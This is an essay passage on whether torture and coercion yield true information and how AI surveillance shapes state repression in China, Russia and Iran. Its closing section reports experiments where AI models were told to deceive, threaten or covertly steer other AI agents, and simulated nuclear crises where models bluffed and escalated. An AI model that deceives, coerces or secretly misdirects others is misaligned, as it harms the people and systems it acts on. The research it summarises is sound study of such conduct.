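This torture can't have helped Cortés take the Aztec capital, because the city had already fallen. The siege had lasted about three months, and thousands of fighters from neighbouring peoples had joined the Spaniards. Afterwards the victors collected gold worth 380,000 pesos, much less than the soldiers expected, and some suspected Cortés of planning to keep the rest. According to one soldier, Cortés was reluctant to torture the emperor and agreed mainly to clear himself.

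Cuauhtémoc said he had ordered the gold thrown into the lake. Divers found little there, and one later search brought up ornaments worth about 100 pesos, but the Spaniards recovered a golden sun and some jewels from a pond near his palace. They also tortured the lord of Tlacopan, who said he had hidden treasure at some houses about twelve miles from his town. When soldiers took him there, he admitted he had made it up in the hope of dying on the way.

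The torture therefore produced some true information, which was worth far less than the Spaniards had hoped, and one story that was entirely made up. The Spaniards could tell the true information from the false because they could go and check.

They had no such check four years later, when Cortés questioned Cuauhtémoc and other lords about an alleged plot to kill him. Cortés wrote that they all confessed, and he hanged Cuauhtémoc. One of his soldiers thought there was no evidence for the plot, and a descendant of one of the accused lords wrote that Cortés had invented it.

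### Why the interrogator has to check

A prisoner who knows nothing has the same reason to talk as one who knows the answer, because talking might stop the pain. Suppose an army holds 100 prisoners, 30 of whom have each hidden a gun. Under torture, 60 percent of those 30 reveal the true hiding place, and 60 percent of the other 70 invent one. The army now has 60 addresses, of which 18 are right. That is 30 percent, the same as the share of prisoners who had a gun to begin with, so the fact that a prisoner talked tells the army nothing. (These figures are invented.)

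The rule for obedience also applies to telling the truth under torture. If the interrogator can't tell true answers from false ones, lying is as safe as being honest, so more pain gives prisoners no reason to tell the truth. An interrogator must already have some information to get more through violence, whereas Zhukov's armies use violence as a substitute for information.

Some answers are much easier to check than others. An interrogator can check a password by trying it on the computer, but may be unable to check a prisoner's account of what his friends plan to do next month until it is too late.

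Even a prisoner who knows the answer may doubt that giving it will end the torture. *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (2016), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely, models an interrogator who can't commit to stopping or to continuing. This gives an informed prisoner two reasons to hold out. If he reveals something, the interrogator learns that the prisoner is worth torturing and is tempted to demand more. If he stays silent for long enough, the interrogator may conclude that he knows nothing and give up.

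Researchers can't experiment with torture, but they have tested milder pressure in a laboratory. In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (2005), Melissa Russano, Christian Meissner and colleagues had students solve problems beside a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The partner got some students to cheat by sharing an answer. An interrogator who didn't know which students had cheated then accused every student of cheating. Without special tactics, 46 percent of the guilty students and 6 percent of the innocent ones signed a confession. When the interrogator played down the offence and offered a deal, those figures rose to 87 and 43 percent.

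If half the students were guilty, pressure would have lowered the share of confessions that were true from 88 percent to 67 percent, even though it produced more true confessions. Nobody threatened to hurt these students, so these percentages don't apply to torture, but the same problem should arise whenever innocent people can end the pressure by agreeing.

Torture can be useful to a ruler even if it doesn't reveal any information. For example, a ruler who wants a confession to read out at a show trial can use a false one.

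### The CIA and the Senate

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held more than a hundred suspected members of al-Qaeda and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on some of them. The programme ran from 2002 to 2007, and the Senate's investigation of it drew on 6.2 million pages of CIA files (Calabresi, 2014).

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) concluded that the CIA's "enhanced interrogation techniques" were not an effective way to get intelligence or cooperation. Of the 39 prisoners known to have been subjected to them, seven produced no intelligence while in CIA custody. Several prisoners made things up, and others gave accurate intelligence before or without being subjected to the techniques. The committee also examined 20 successes that the CIA had credited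 to the techniques. It found that some had no connection to what the prisoner had said, and that in the rest the CIA already had the information from another source or had got it from the prisoner before using the techniques.

That leaves 32 of the 39 who did produce some intelligence. But the CIA usually started the harsh treatment soon after a prisoner arrived, so in many cases there was no long period of ordinary questioning to compare it with.

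False answers can also do harm if officials want to believe them. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a prisoner whom the CIA had sent to Egypt, said that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, used this in a speech to the United Nations in February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Al-Libi later withdrew the claim and said he had lied to escape mistreatment.

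The CIA (2014) rejected the committee's claim that the programme had produced no unique intelligence that stopped plots, led to captures or saved lives. But it took no position on whether it could have got the same intelligence by other means, and wrote that the answer "is and will forever remain unknowable". Roll Call's *CIA Director* (2014) reports that the agency's director, John Brennan, said much the same about cause and effect at a press conference.

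The two sides therefore disagree less about torture than they seem to. The CIA defended the results of its whole detention programme, which included ordinary questioning, and didn't claim that torture had been necessary. The committee has the better evidence on the 20 cases, because it compared the CIA's claims with the dates and sources in the CIA's own files. Its general conclusion is less secure, because its staff worked from documents without interviewing the officers involved, and Republican members of the committee rejected the finding.

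The CIA could have learned more about whether its techniques worked while the programme was running. The Council on Foreign Relations points to a passage in which the agency agreed "in full" that it had never done its own comprehensive analysis of the question. Like the American planners who kept bombing insecure hamlets in Vietnam, the agency continued a violent policy without properly testing its effects.

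### Slow torture in the Inquisition's archives

The best evidence that torture can produce true information comes from the Spanish Inquisition, whose courts kept detailed records. The political scientist Ron Hassner studied 1,046 cases from the court in Toledo between 1575 and 1610. According to *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a summary of his findings, the inquisitors tortured 123 of the suspects, about one in eight. Of those, 29 percent confessed, and every confession matched what the court already knew closely enough to lead to a conviction.

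The inquisitors might hold a suspect for years while they gathered evidence from other people. They didn't tell him the charges, and while torturing him they usually told him only to tell the truth. A suspect who didn't know what they wanted to hear would have found it harder to please them with a lie. Witchcraft courts in the same period were less careful. They tortured suspects until they confessed, and the confessions included impossible things.

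Hassner also compared what people said in the torture chamber with what other witnesses said without torture. He reports, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020), that the two groups gave matching information about collaborators, places, events and religious practices. This is good evidence that much of the information was true, but it also means that the inquisitors could get much of it without torture.

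Pedro Rodríguez Saz's case in Mexico City in May 1596 shows why the other witnesses mattered. He first insisted that the witnesses against him were lying. Under torture, he described a Jewish fast and named six people he said had attended it with him. An innocent man who knew the other suspects might have said something similar. The inquisitors could trust his account only as far as it agreed with other evidence.

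In some of the Mexican cases, the court learned very little from torture that was new. *Corroborative Torture* (Hassner, 2022) examines eleven people whom the inquisitors tortured late in a wave of trials. Several witnesses had already identified each of them as secretly practising Judaism, and the torture produced no new names. Hassner calls this torture corroborative, in contrast to the inquisitors' earlier, exploratory torture.

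There is also some doubt about how much the matching answers prove. Suspects in a small community might have guessed which friends were under suspicion, and everyone knew roughly which practices the Inquisition punished. Agreement about the date and place of a particular meal is stronger evidence than agreement that someone fasted. We don't know how many of the 71 percent in Toledo who never confessed had something to confess. The historian Soyer (2017) thinks the Inquisition's record in Spain and Portugal offers far more evidence that torture is counterproductive than that it works.

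In *Intelligence and Interrogation*, a list of his publications with summaries, Hassner writes that torture has at times forced people to reveal important truths they would otherwise have kept back, but that it is slow and usually gives only fragments. He rejects the "ticking bomb" argument, which imagines torturing a terrorist to find a bomb before it explodes. He thinks history has no example even remotely like this. An interrogator in such a hurry would have no time for the checks the inquisitors relied on.

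Television gives a different impression of torture than the records do. Hajjar's *Does Torture Work* (2016) cites a count of 12 torture scenes on prime-time American network television between 1995 and 1999, and another of 897 between 2002 and 2007. Hajjar thinks positive portrayals in series such as *24* helped persuade people that torture could save them. This somewhat supports Miller's suggestion that an AI might learn from its training data that threats work.

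### Informers and friendly questions

In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali surveys twentieth-century torture in many countries and is more pessimistic than Hassner. Rejali argues that organized torture tends to yield poor information, draw in many innocent people and erode interrogators' other skills. Police depend heavily on what the public tells them, and even the Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, got much of its information from informers and denunciations. If torture makes people unwilling to talk to the police, the police can lose more information than they gain.

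French paratroopers tortured many people while breaking up a rebel network in Algiers in 1957, and some of their officers credited torture with the victory. Rejali gives more weight to informers and to the army's tight control of the Muslim districts. The two explanations are hard to separate because some people may have become informers out of fear of torture.

Interrogators can also try rapport, which means treating a suspect with respect and listening to him while still seeking answers. Laurence Alison and colleagues (2013), in *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, analysed 418 recorded British police interviews with 29 terrorism suspects, all later convicted. They rated how the interviewers behaved, how the suspects responded and how much useful information the interviews produced. Suspects tended to cooperate more when interviewers were respectful, and interviews with more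 cooperative suspects tended to produce more useful information. Even a little hostility or judgement from interviewers was associated with less useful information.

For *Interviewing High Value Detainees* (2014), Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues questioned 34 interrogators and 30 former or current detainees from several countries about interviews they remembered. Detainees were 14 times more likely to disclose information early in an interview when the interrogator built rapport, and four times more likely to confess when the interrogator was neutral and respectful.

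In both studies, suspects' cooperation may have led to the rapport rather than resulted from it, because it is easier to be pleasant to a suspect who is already cooperating. The British police weren't torturing anyone, so their interviews can't show how rapport compares with torture. Goodman-Delahunty's study covered coercive methods, but it relied on the memories of a small number of people, and interrogators may prefer to remember that decent methods worked.

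A proper test would assign prisoners at random to torture or to rapport, and the researchers would already know what each prisoner was hiding. *Toward a Science of Torture?* argues that a rigorous comparison is impossible and that attempting one would plainly be unethical. A study using volunteers and harmless secrets wouldn't settle the question, because the volunteers would know that the researchers had to let them go. Torture has sometimes produced true information when interrogators could check it, but nobody has shown that it produces more than patient questioning does.

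### A controller that can check

A controller with extensive surveillance could check answers much faster than Cortés's divers could. If a prisoner says he met someone at a farm on Tuesday, phone records might confirm it in seconds. Lying would become riskier, so torture might produce true answers more often. The same records could help the controller identify people who know nothing.

But a controller that has the phone records may already know about the farm. Torture can add useful information only when the controller doesn't know the answer but could verify it, as with a password. Better surveillance could reduce or increase the number of such answers, and so the value of torture. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller wants to know 100 things, of which it already knows 20, could check 20 more and could not check the other 60. Torture could help with 20 of them. If, with better surveillance,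 the controller knew 75 and could check 15 more, torture could help with only 15. If it instead knew 40 and could check 45 more, torture could help with 45.

Surveillance could make gentler methods of questioning more effective. Hanns Scharff, who questioned captured Allied pilots for the German air force in the Second World War, was friendly to them and gave the impression that he already knew almost everything. Pilots often confirmed or corrected a detail without realizing that they had told him anything new. A controller with good enough surveillance would actually know as much as Scharff seemed to know.

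## How states with AI surveillance repress

Theorists disagree about how a government's repression will change as it learns more about its people. Zhukov expects it to need less violence, while Dragu and Lupu expect it to do more to stop opponents before they act. Researchers can start to test these predictions because several governments now use facial recognition, phone tracking and linked databases against their opponents.

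### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed figures come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) covers 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. It matches these with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

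Police bought more of this software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more cameras. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those hired worked at desks.

Because police buy software where people are already restless, Beraja and colleagues used weather to predict unrest, as Ritter and Conrad had done. They estimated when unrest was likely in each prefecture from 18 weather measurements and whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest where police already had more facial recognition.

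Buying one standard deviation more facial recognition software for police cut the effect of conditions ripe for unrest by about a quarter. If such conditions normally led to eight extra incidents, they would lead to about six with the added software. Where police had also bought many cameras, the effect fell by more than half, but cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result probably isn't just due to well-run local governments having less unrest.

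The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The estimate for software alone is significant only at the 10 percent level in two of the four versions of the model. Under average conditions, prefectures with more software had almost exactly as much unrest as those with less, possibly because police bought the software where they expected trouble. Still, the study is better evidence that facial recognition dampened surges of unrest than that it reduced unrest overall.

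The news reports could also undercount protests. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors usually leave local unrest alone, and they found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event. But police forces that buy facial recognition may also get better at keeping protests out of the news, which would look like a drop in protests in the data.

We also can't tell whether the software worked as a threat, by keeping people at home, or as brute force, by helping the police lock up organizers before a march. The data would look the same in both cases, with no protest recorded.

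Repression also seems to have helped the firms that sold the tools. Two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses.

### More arrests and less welfare

A ruler who can't tell his committed opponents from people who are mildly unhappy has a reason to keep the whole population content, for example with welfare. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that once surveillance lets the ruler find and arrest the committed opponents, the others have nobody to organize them, and he can spend less on keeping them happy.

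Xu tested the argument on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance system. Its first phase linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and some 280 others finished later. Xu compared how county budgets changed in the two groups. Security spending rose 11.6 percent more in the early group than in the later one, although two other methods gave figures of 3.6 and 6.9 percent. In the average county in the early group, security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more than in the later group, and welfare spending rose by about 31 million less. Farm spending also grew more slowly. Together, the welfare and farm shortfalls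 exceeded the extra security spending, so that spending alone can't account for them.

The second phase added street cameras, which 660 counties piloted in three waves. Using a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, Xu found that pilot counties had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, which is large relative to the average of 0.13. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide.

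Xu's evidence has limits. Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing, and the spending data end only two years after the first phase. The ministry had honoured the 40 early prefectures for excellent work, so they may have had ambitious police forces whose budgets would have grown anyway, although spending in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The prisoner list includes only cases that human rights groups heard about. Much of the system was not AI, so the results are stronger evidence of what officials do with better information in general than of what they do with AI.

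If Xu is right, surveillance makes coercion more worthwhile relative to co-optation. This gives Miller's claim some support, because it suggests that a controller would shift towards coercion as its information improved, though towards quiet arrests rather than torture or massacre. The careers of China's county leaders depend on local stability, so they have reason to aim for an absence of protest. We can't infer that they would make the same choice if they needed willing cooperation.

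Digital surveillance may also do less political damage than informers. In an experiment, Xu (2023) gave college students in two regions of China information about either digital or in-person surveillance. Both kinds deterred political participation, but digital surveillance did less harm to the students' trust in other people and to the regime's legitimacy. Xu attributes this to the absence of a human being intruding on their private lives. Digital surveillance could therefore spare a controller some of the mistrust that the Stasi's informers left behind in East Germany, but students' reactions to reading about surveillance are weak evidence of how people respond to living under it for years.

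### Internet access and killing in Syria

Surveillance can also affect whom a government kills. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, studied how the Syrian government used internet access during the civil war. Leaving the internet on lets a government's opponents organize, but it also lets the government read their messages and find particular people. The government loses that information if it cuts off their access.

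Gohdes used software to classify reports of government killings as targeted or untargeted (Belfer Center). In early results, Gohdes (2014) reported that about one in four killings was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

This fits Kalyvas's view that armies use indiscriminate violence when they lack information. But these figures are shares of killings, so they don't show whether the government killed fewer people where the internet worked. Even there, about three-quarters of the killings were untargeted.

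The digital rights group EFF describes an earlier analysis in which Gohdes found that killings rose just before national internet outages as well as during them. A loss of information can't explain the rise before an outage. The government may have planned the attacks first and then cut the connection to hide them or to confuse its enemies. Witnesses may also have reported fewer details while offline, which would make some targeted killings look untargeted.

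### Mass detention in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities surveilled people extensively and detained perhaps a million, mostly Uyghurs and other Muslims. The police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that it combined biometric, medical, location and communications data with records as mundane as second-hand car sales. Some of the cameras feeding into it ran software designed to recognize Uyghurs by their appearance.

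For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app that officials used with the platform. The app flagged 36 types of people for investigation, mostly for legal behaviour such as avoiding their neighbours, often leaving by the back door or using an unusual amount of electricity.

According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent more than 15,000 of them to the camps, which they called "education and training", and about 700 to criminal detention.

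This was selective on paper, because the police had a name and a reason for each person, but the reasons were so broad that they covered much of ordinary Uyghur life. Obeying the law didn't keep people safe, and they couldn't easily avoid suspicious behaviour because nobody had told them what counted as suspicious. So q in the rule for obedience was high, even though the police had an enormous amount of data.

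A lack of computing power was only part of the problem. Sania and colleagues report that the cameras used advanced image recognition but that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined who was detained. Better predictions might have reduced detentions if officials had wanted to find a few violent people, but would have made less difference if they wanted to change how a whole people lived.

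China's government says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since December 2016. Outsiders can't easily check this, and even if it is true, it doesn't show that threats worked, because detention on this scale, like the Soviet deportations from western Ukraine, could stop attacks by physically removing people who might carry them out. Xinjiang also shows a gap in the evidence from the rest of China, because Beraja and colleagues' main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of Xinjiang's police contracts for facial recognition.

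### Moscow's metro

Moscow has used surveillance for much narrower repression. The city presented Sfera, a facial-recognition system in its metro, as a modern way to pay fares. By 2022, according to Sania and colleagues, the police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

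One such case reached the European Court of Human Rights. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of this online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European court ruled that Russia had violated his rights.

A fine is a mild punishment, but the man might otherwise have gone unnoticed. This roughly fits Zhukov and the research on ordinary crime, which suggest that punishment can be less severe if the police make it more certain. But Russia also gives some critics long prison sentences, so one protester's fine doesn't mean that the system as a whole has become mild.

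### Iran's massacres

Iran also had extensive surveillance before its latest crackdown. UN News (2025) describes Nazer, a government app that lets vetted citizens report women who aren't wearing the mandatory hijab. UN investigators quoted in *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent* also mention drones and facial recognition. *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran in 2025*, by the UN's special rapporteur on Iran (Sato, 2026), adds that people have to register their SIM cards and that intelligence agencies reportedly collected social media follower lists in bulk.

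This didn't stop Iranians from protesting. Demonstrations over the economy began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January, the government cut off the internet and telephones. The next day, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered a crackdown "without any restraint". Witnesses saw security forces fire into crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns.

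Iran's government says 3,117 people died. Sato cites a count of 7,015 confirmed deaths by mid-February, with another 11,744 under review, and says other sources gave figures in the tens of thousands. Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026) calls January the deadliest period of repression by the Iranian authorities in its decades of research.

In the large cities, security forces had first relied on shotgun pellets, and Middle East Eye reports that human rights groups saw the use of live ammunition as a major shift. The sequence resembles what Gohdes found in Syria. *Repression in the Digital Age*, a review on the blog abuaardvark of Gohdes's book of the same name, explains her argument that governments shut down the internet when protests threaten to get out of hand, and then use violence more widely because they can no longer identify their opponents.

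But a loss of information probably wasn't the main reason for the killing. By the UN mission's account, millions of people were in the streets, and the police couldn't have arrested them all that night even if cameras had recognized every face. The shutdown also made it harder for protesters to coordinate and hid the killing from the rest of the country, which would have been reason enough to impose it.

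Surveillance became more useful to Iran's government after the crowds had gone home. Ynetnews' *Iran's crackdown continues* reports that the authorities used it to track protesters in the following weeks. A week after two sisters protested, agents came for them at two in the morning and made them hand over their phone passwords. One human rights organization estimated more than 50,000 arrests by mid-February.

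Identifying people later weakens the protection that a large crowd normally gives its members. If two million Iranians protested, for example, 50,000 arrests would mean a risk of one in 40, compared with about one in 500 on the police figures from Chile. (The two million is only an illustration, and we don't know how many of the arrests depended on surveillance.)

The punishments were also extremely severe, and surveillance added to the violence instead of replacing it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reported in September that the authorities were executing protesters and dissidents every week. Iran International's *Iran executed over 2,000 people in past year, rights group says* (2026) reports at least 2,003 executions for all offences in a year, up 29 percent.

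Many Iranians say the campaign is working. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) describes people who are tempted to protest but too afraid to do it, while state media show confessions and news of executions. But the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and a 2025 law punishes unauthorized marches in wartime with five to ten years in prison. The war may also keep people off the streets for other reasons, and many of those most willing to protest are dead or in jail.

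Iran's history also suggests that the fear may not last. The authorities killed hundreds of protesters in 2019 and at least 551 in 2022. Neither crackdown prevented the protests that began in December 2025.

### Secrecy and sales claims

Outsiders often can't tell how much of this repression depends on AI. In Glukhin's case, the European court had to infer that the police had used facial recognition, partly because Russian law didn't require them to record its use. Sania and colleagues found little information about how anyone had tested the systems in Moscow and Xinjiang. They could also compare only systems with enough public documentation in English, which left out the most secret ones.

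Purchasing records are more reliable, but they show only what a police force bought. The software may work badly, or sit unused because nobody has connected it to the cameras. The companies that sell it have a reason to exaggerate what it can do. Governments do too, because a camera that can't recognize people can still deter those who believe it can.

It is also hard to separate the effects of AI from those of the governments that use it. China, Russia and Iran all repressed their opponents long before they had facial recognition, and they may have bought it because they were planning to repress more, so we can't learn much about AI's effects by comparing them with democracies. Beraja and Xu avoid part of this problem by comparing places within China, but their results may not apply to a weaker state or one that depends on foreign suppliers.

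### When AI misleads a ruler

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may leave autocrats worse informed, whereas we have so far assumed that surveillance gives rulers accurate information. Elections and a free press can alert a democratic government to its mistakes. An autocrat who lacks them may turn to machine learning, but a model his officials trained on distorted data can repeat their assumptions in output that looks objective.

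In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue that AI learns from data shaped by censorship and fear. If people never criticize the government online, a system trained on their posts has few examples of what a real opponent writes. Xu also acknowledges that preventive repression could make people hide their views, leaving the ruler less informed in the long run. This is a digital version of the dictator's dilemma. Xu thinks governments can reduce the problem by keeping repression mild and out of sight, which Iran has not done.

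Officials can make the data worse by telling their superiors what they want to hear. In 2019, the *New York Times* reported on leaked documents about Wang Yongzhi, an official in Xinjiang who had released more than 7,000 people from the camps. The party removed and prosecuted him. Other officials could see that it was safer to keep people locked up. If nobody releases the people the platform flags, every detention looks like a success, because nobody finds out how many of those people were harmless.

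False matches are a further problem because opponents are rare. Suppose a city of ten million people has 1,000 secret organizers, and a system flags 90 percent of them and only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 900 organizers and about 10,000 innocent people, so about eleven of every twelve people flagged will be innocent.

The threat can still give people a strong reason not to organize, since in this example an organizer has a 90 percent chance of punishment and an innocent person has a 0.1 percent chance. But the police have also imprisoned 10,000 innocent people, whose families may be angry. The police may also conclude from the number of arrests that the opposition is about eleven times as large as it is, and crack down harder.

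Mistakes matter even more when the punishment is death. Israel's military used a system called Lavender to recommend people in Gaza as targets. Sania and colleagues report that it had a 10 percent error rate and could treat frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, although these are common in wartime. The military says that analysts check each target against its rules and international law, but investigative reports describe analysts spending about 20 seconds on a target, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man. People who order violence from a list of names can believe it is selective even when many of the names are wrong.

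The argument that AI misleads autocrats has limits, though. People can hide their opinions more easily than their movements, and a government that knows who met whom may not need to know what they think. If Beraja and colleagues are right, facial recognition helped Chinese police contain unrest despite any errors it made. False matches may also matter little to a ruler who doesn't mind locking up innocent people.

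Missing a real threat would be more dangerous for a dictator than a false alarm, and he might not find out until too late. Of the six systems Sania and colleagues studied, officials are known to have formally shut down only one, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud. Its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch, and the city dropped it after a series of audits. A dictator could order similar audits in secret, but he would need auditors who weren't afraid to tell him his system didn't work.

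## Experiments that let AI models threaten, punish or persuade

The controllers discussed so far have all been people, some of them using AI tools. Researchers can also give an AI model the chance to coerce someone, then see whether it chooses coercion over other methods and whether the coercion works. Few experiments test both. In some, the researchers told the model to make threats, so it didn't choose them. Others ended before anyone could respond to a threat.

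### Lies, arguments and threats between AI agents

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, compared coercion with other kinds of influence in more than 52,000 conversations between pairs of AI agents. One agent, the influencer, tried to get something from the other, the target. The researchers told the influencer to use persuasion, coercion or deception (getting the target to believe something false). In comparison runs, they didn't ask it to use any undue influence.

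In three of the tasks, the target was a reviewer with good reason to refuse. The influencer tried to get it to approve a proposal with data-protection problems, computer code with a security flaw, or a research report that didn't follow the plan its authors had registered in advance. In a fourth task, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for users who wanted different times. Six models played the influencer in these tasks, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Each faced three targets: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini.

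Smith and colleagues made coercion possible by giving the influencer tools that could disrupt the target's work or put a named person at risk of financial and reputational harm. The target saw system alerts when the influencer used these tools, which made the threats credible.

The table shows the results for each instruction. The influencer got its preferred meeting time in only 2.7 percent of the comparison runs.

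| Instruction | Change in approvals, three review tasks (percentage points) | Got preferred meeting time (%) | No meeting agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive | +31 | 70 | 13 |
| Persuade | +19 | 36 | 35 |
| Coerce | +6 | 54 | 45 |

Coercion did worst in the reviews. It made no difference in the data-protection task, and raised approvals by about 14 points for the code and 9 for the report. The average is low partly because some influencers wouldn't use coercion; Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95 percent of its coercion runs. In runs where the influencer made a real attempt and kept to its instructions, coercion raised approvals by 15 points, compared with 18 for persuasion and 36 for deception. Smith and colleagues think the 15-point figure is too high, and a method that corrects for which influencers made the attempt gives 6 to 10 points.

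In the scheduling task, threats won the preferred time more often than arguments did, but nearly half of the negotiations with threats ended with no meeting. Smith and colleagues allowed fewer turns in the coercion runs, which may have raised that share. Targets often offered a compromise, but the influencer held out for everything. As in the bargaining model of war, threats improved the terms when there was a deal but carried a high risk of no deal.

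We also can't attribute all of coercion's small success to the threats. Targets approved 943 requests after a threat, and none of their messages gave the threat as a reason. When targets refused after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80 percent of the time, and 77 percent of the time they said it had no bearing on their decision. They did this even when the named person might suffer.

Influencers that threatened more didn't win more approvals. This is some evidence against a possibility that Smith and colleagues raise, that a target might give in to a threat and cite an argument to save face, as people do. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat in the review tasks, and it won approval in 18 percent of its coercion runs. Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98 percent of its runs and also won approval in 18 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in every run and won approval in 13 and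 12 percent.

Persistence probably explains part of the increase for all three methods. Influencers given one of these instructions could keep trying after a rejection, whereas the comparison runs ended at the target's first decision. The methods also overlapped, since influencers made false claims in 42 percent of the coercion runs and 57 percent of the persuasion runs. Persuasion worked about as well when Smith and colleagues excluded the runs with false claims.

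Because the influencers were following instructions, we can judge their willingness to coerce mainly by their refusals, which differed widely. Across all four tasks, the two Claude models made threats in only 21 of their nearly 4,500 coercion runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every review, and in 64 to 91 percent of their runs they used a tool that put the named person at greater risk. If machine-learning systems converged on coercion independently, as Miller suggests they might, we wouldn't expect such a wide gap between models released within months of each other. The gap more likely comes from differences in training.

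Deception, an easily overlooked alternative to coercion, worked best in these tasks, so an optimizer free to pick any of the three methods would have learned to lie. Deception did best partly because the targets couldn't check many of the claims. Each pair also met only once, so a liar never faced a target it had already fooled. A controller that governs the same people for years would face such targets, and its lies might work less well over time.

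The fifth task tested only persuasion. Two AIs researched the same problem and shared a forum, and one had a hidden instruction to steer the other towards unproductive work. With this steering, the share of runs in which the other AI changed direction rose by 21 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to steer a copy of itself, the share rose by more than 62 points. If a control-maximizing AI used other AIs as guards, it might therefore struggle to frighten them, and its enemies might mislead them easily.

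### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of themselves, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intended action, then secretly chose their actual one from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

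The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". After 77 of them, or 27 percent, the other side de-escalated on the next turn. Payne writes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73 percent includes turns on which the rival carried on as before. Payne also doesn't report how often players de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so we can't tell whether the threats made de-escalation more likely, less likely or neither.

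Most of these threats also came from one model, GPT-5.2, which made 241 of them. It often failed to act on them, and its rivals learned to discount what it said. The 27 percent success rate therefore largely reflects the results of one model that often bluffed. Claude made only 34 threats and its actions matched them more closely, but its success rate was about the same, at 29 percent.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. The rules encouraged this pattern, so it is weak evidence of a deep aversion to backing down. Each turn, the player who had escalated further gained ground in proportion to the gap, and a player who lost enough ground lost the game. The scenarios also included warnings that players who retreated would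 lose their allies or even their government.

Under these rules, a player could win by escalating even if its rival never gave in to a threat. Claude, which escalated steadily, won eight of its twelve games against the other models. Against other models, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in its four games without a deadline and lost them all. It escalated much further in its eight games with a deadline and won six. Winning this way is closer to brute force than to coercion, because the game awarded territory automatically and the loser didn't have to decide to hand it over. The players also couldn't trade or pay for what they wanted, so we can't learn from the game whether they would have preferred to.

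GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for using nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This change matters for predicting what an AI would do, because someone who had tested the model only without a deadline would have thought it much less aggressive than it was. An impatient controller has more reason to choose terror, and a deadline may have a similar effect on a model that otherwise avoids violence.

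### The 95 percent figure

People often quote this study as finding that AI went nuclear in 95 percent of the games, a figure the paper reports for two different results. In 95 percent of games both sides used nuclear signalling, which includes announcements and alerts, and in 95 percent at least one side passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for signalling in its headline, but further down the same page Payne uses it for tactical nuclear use.

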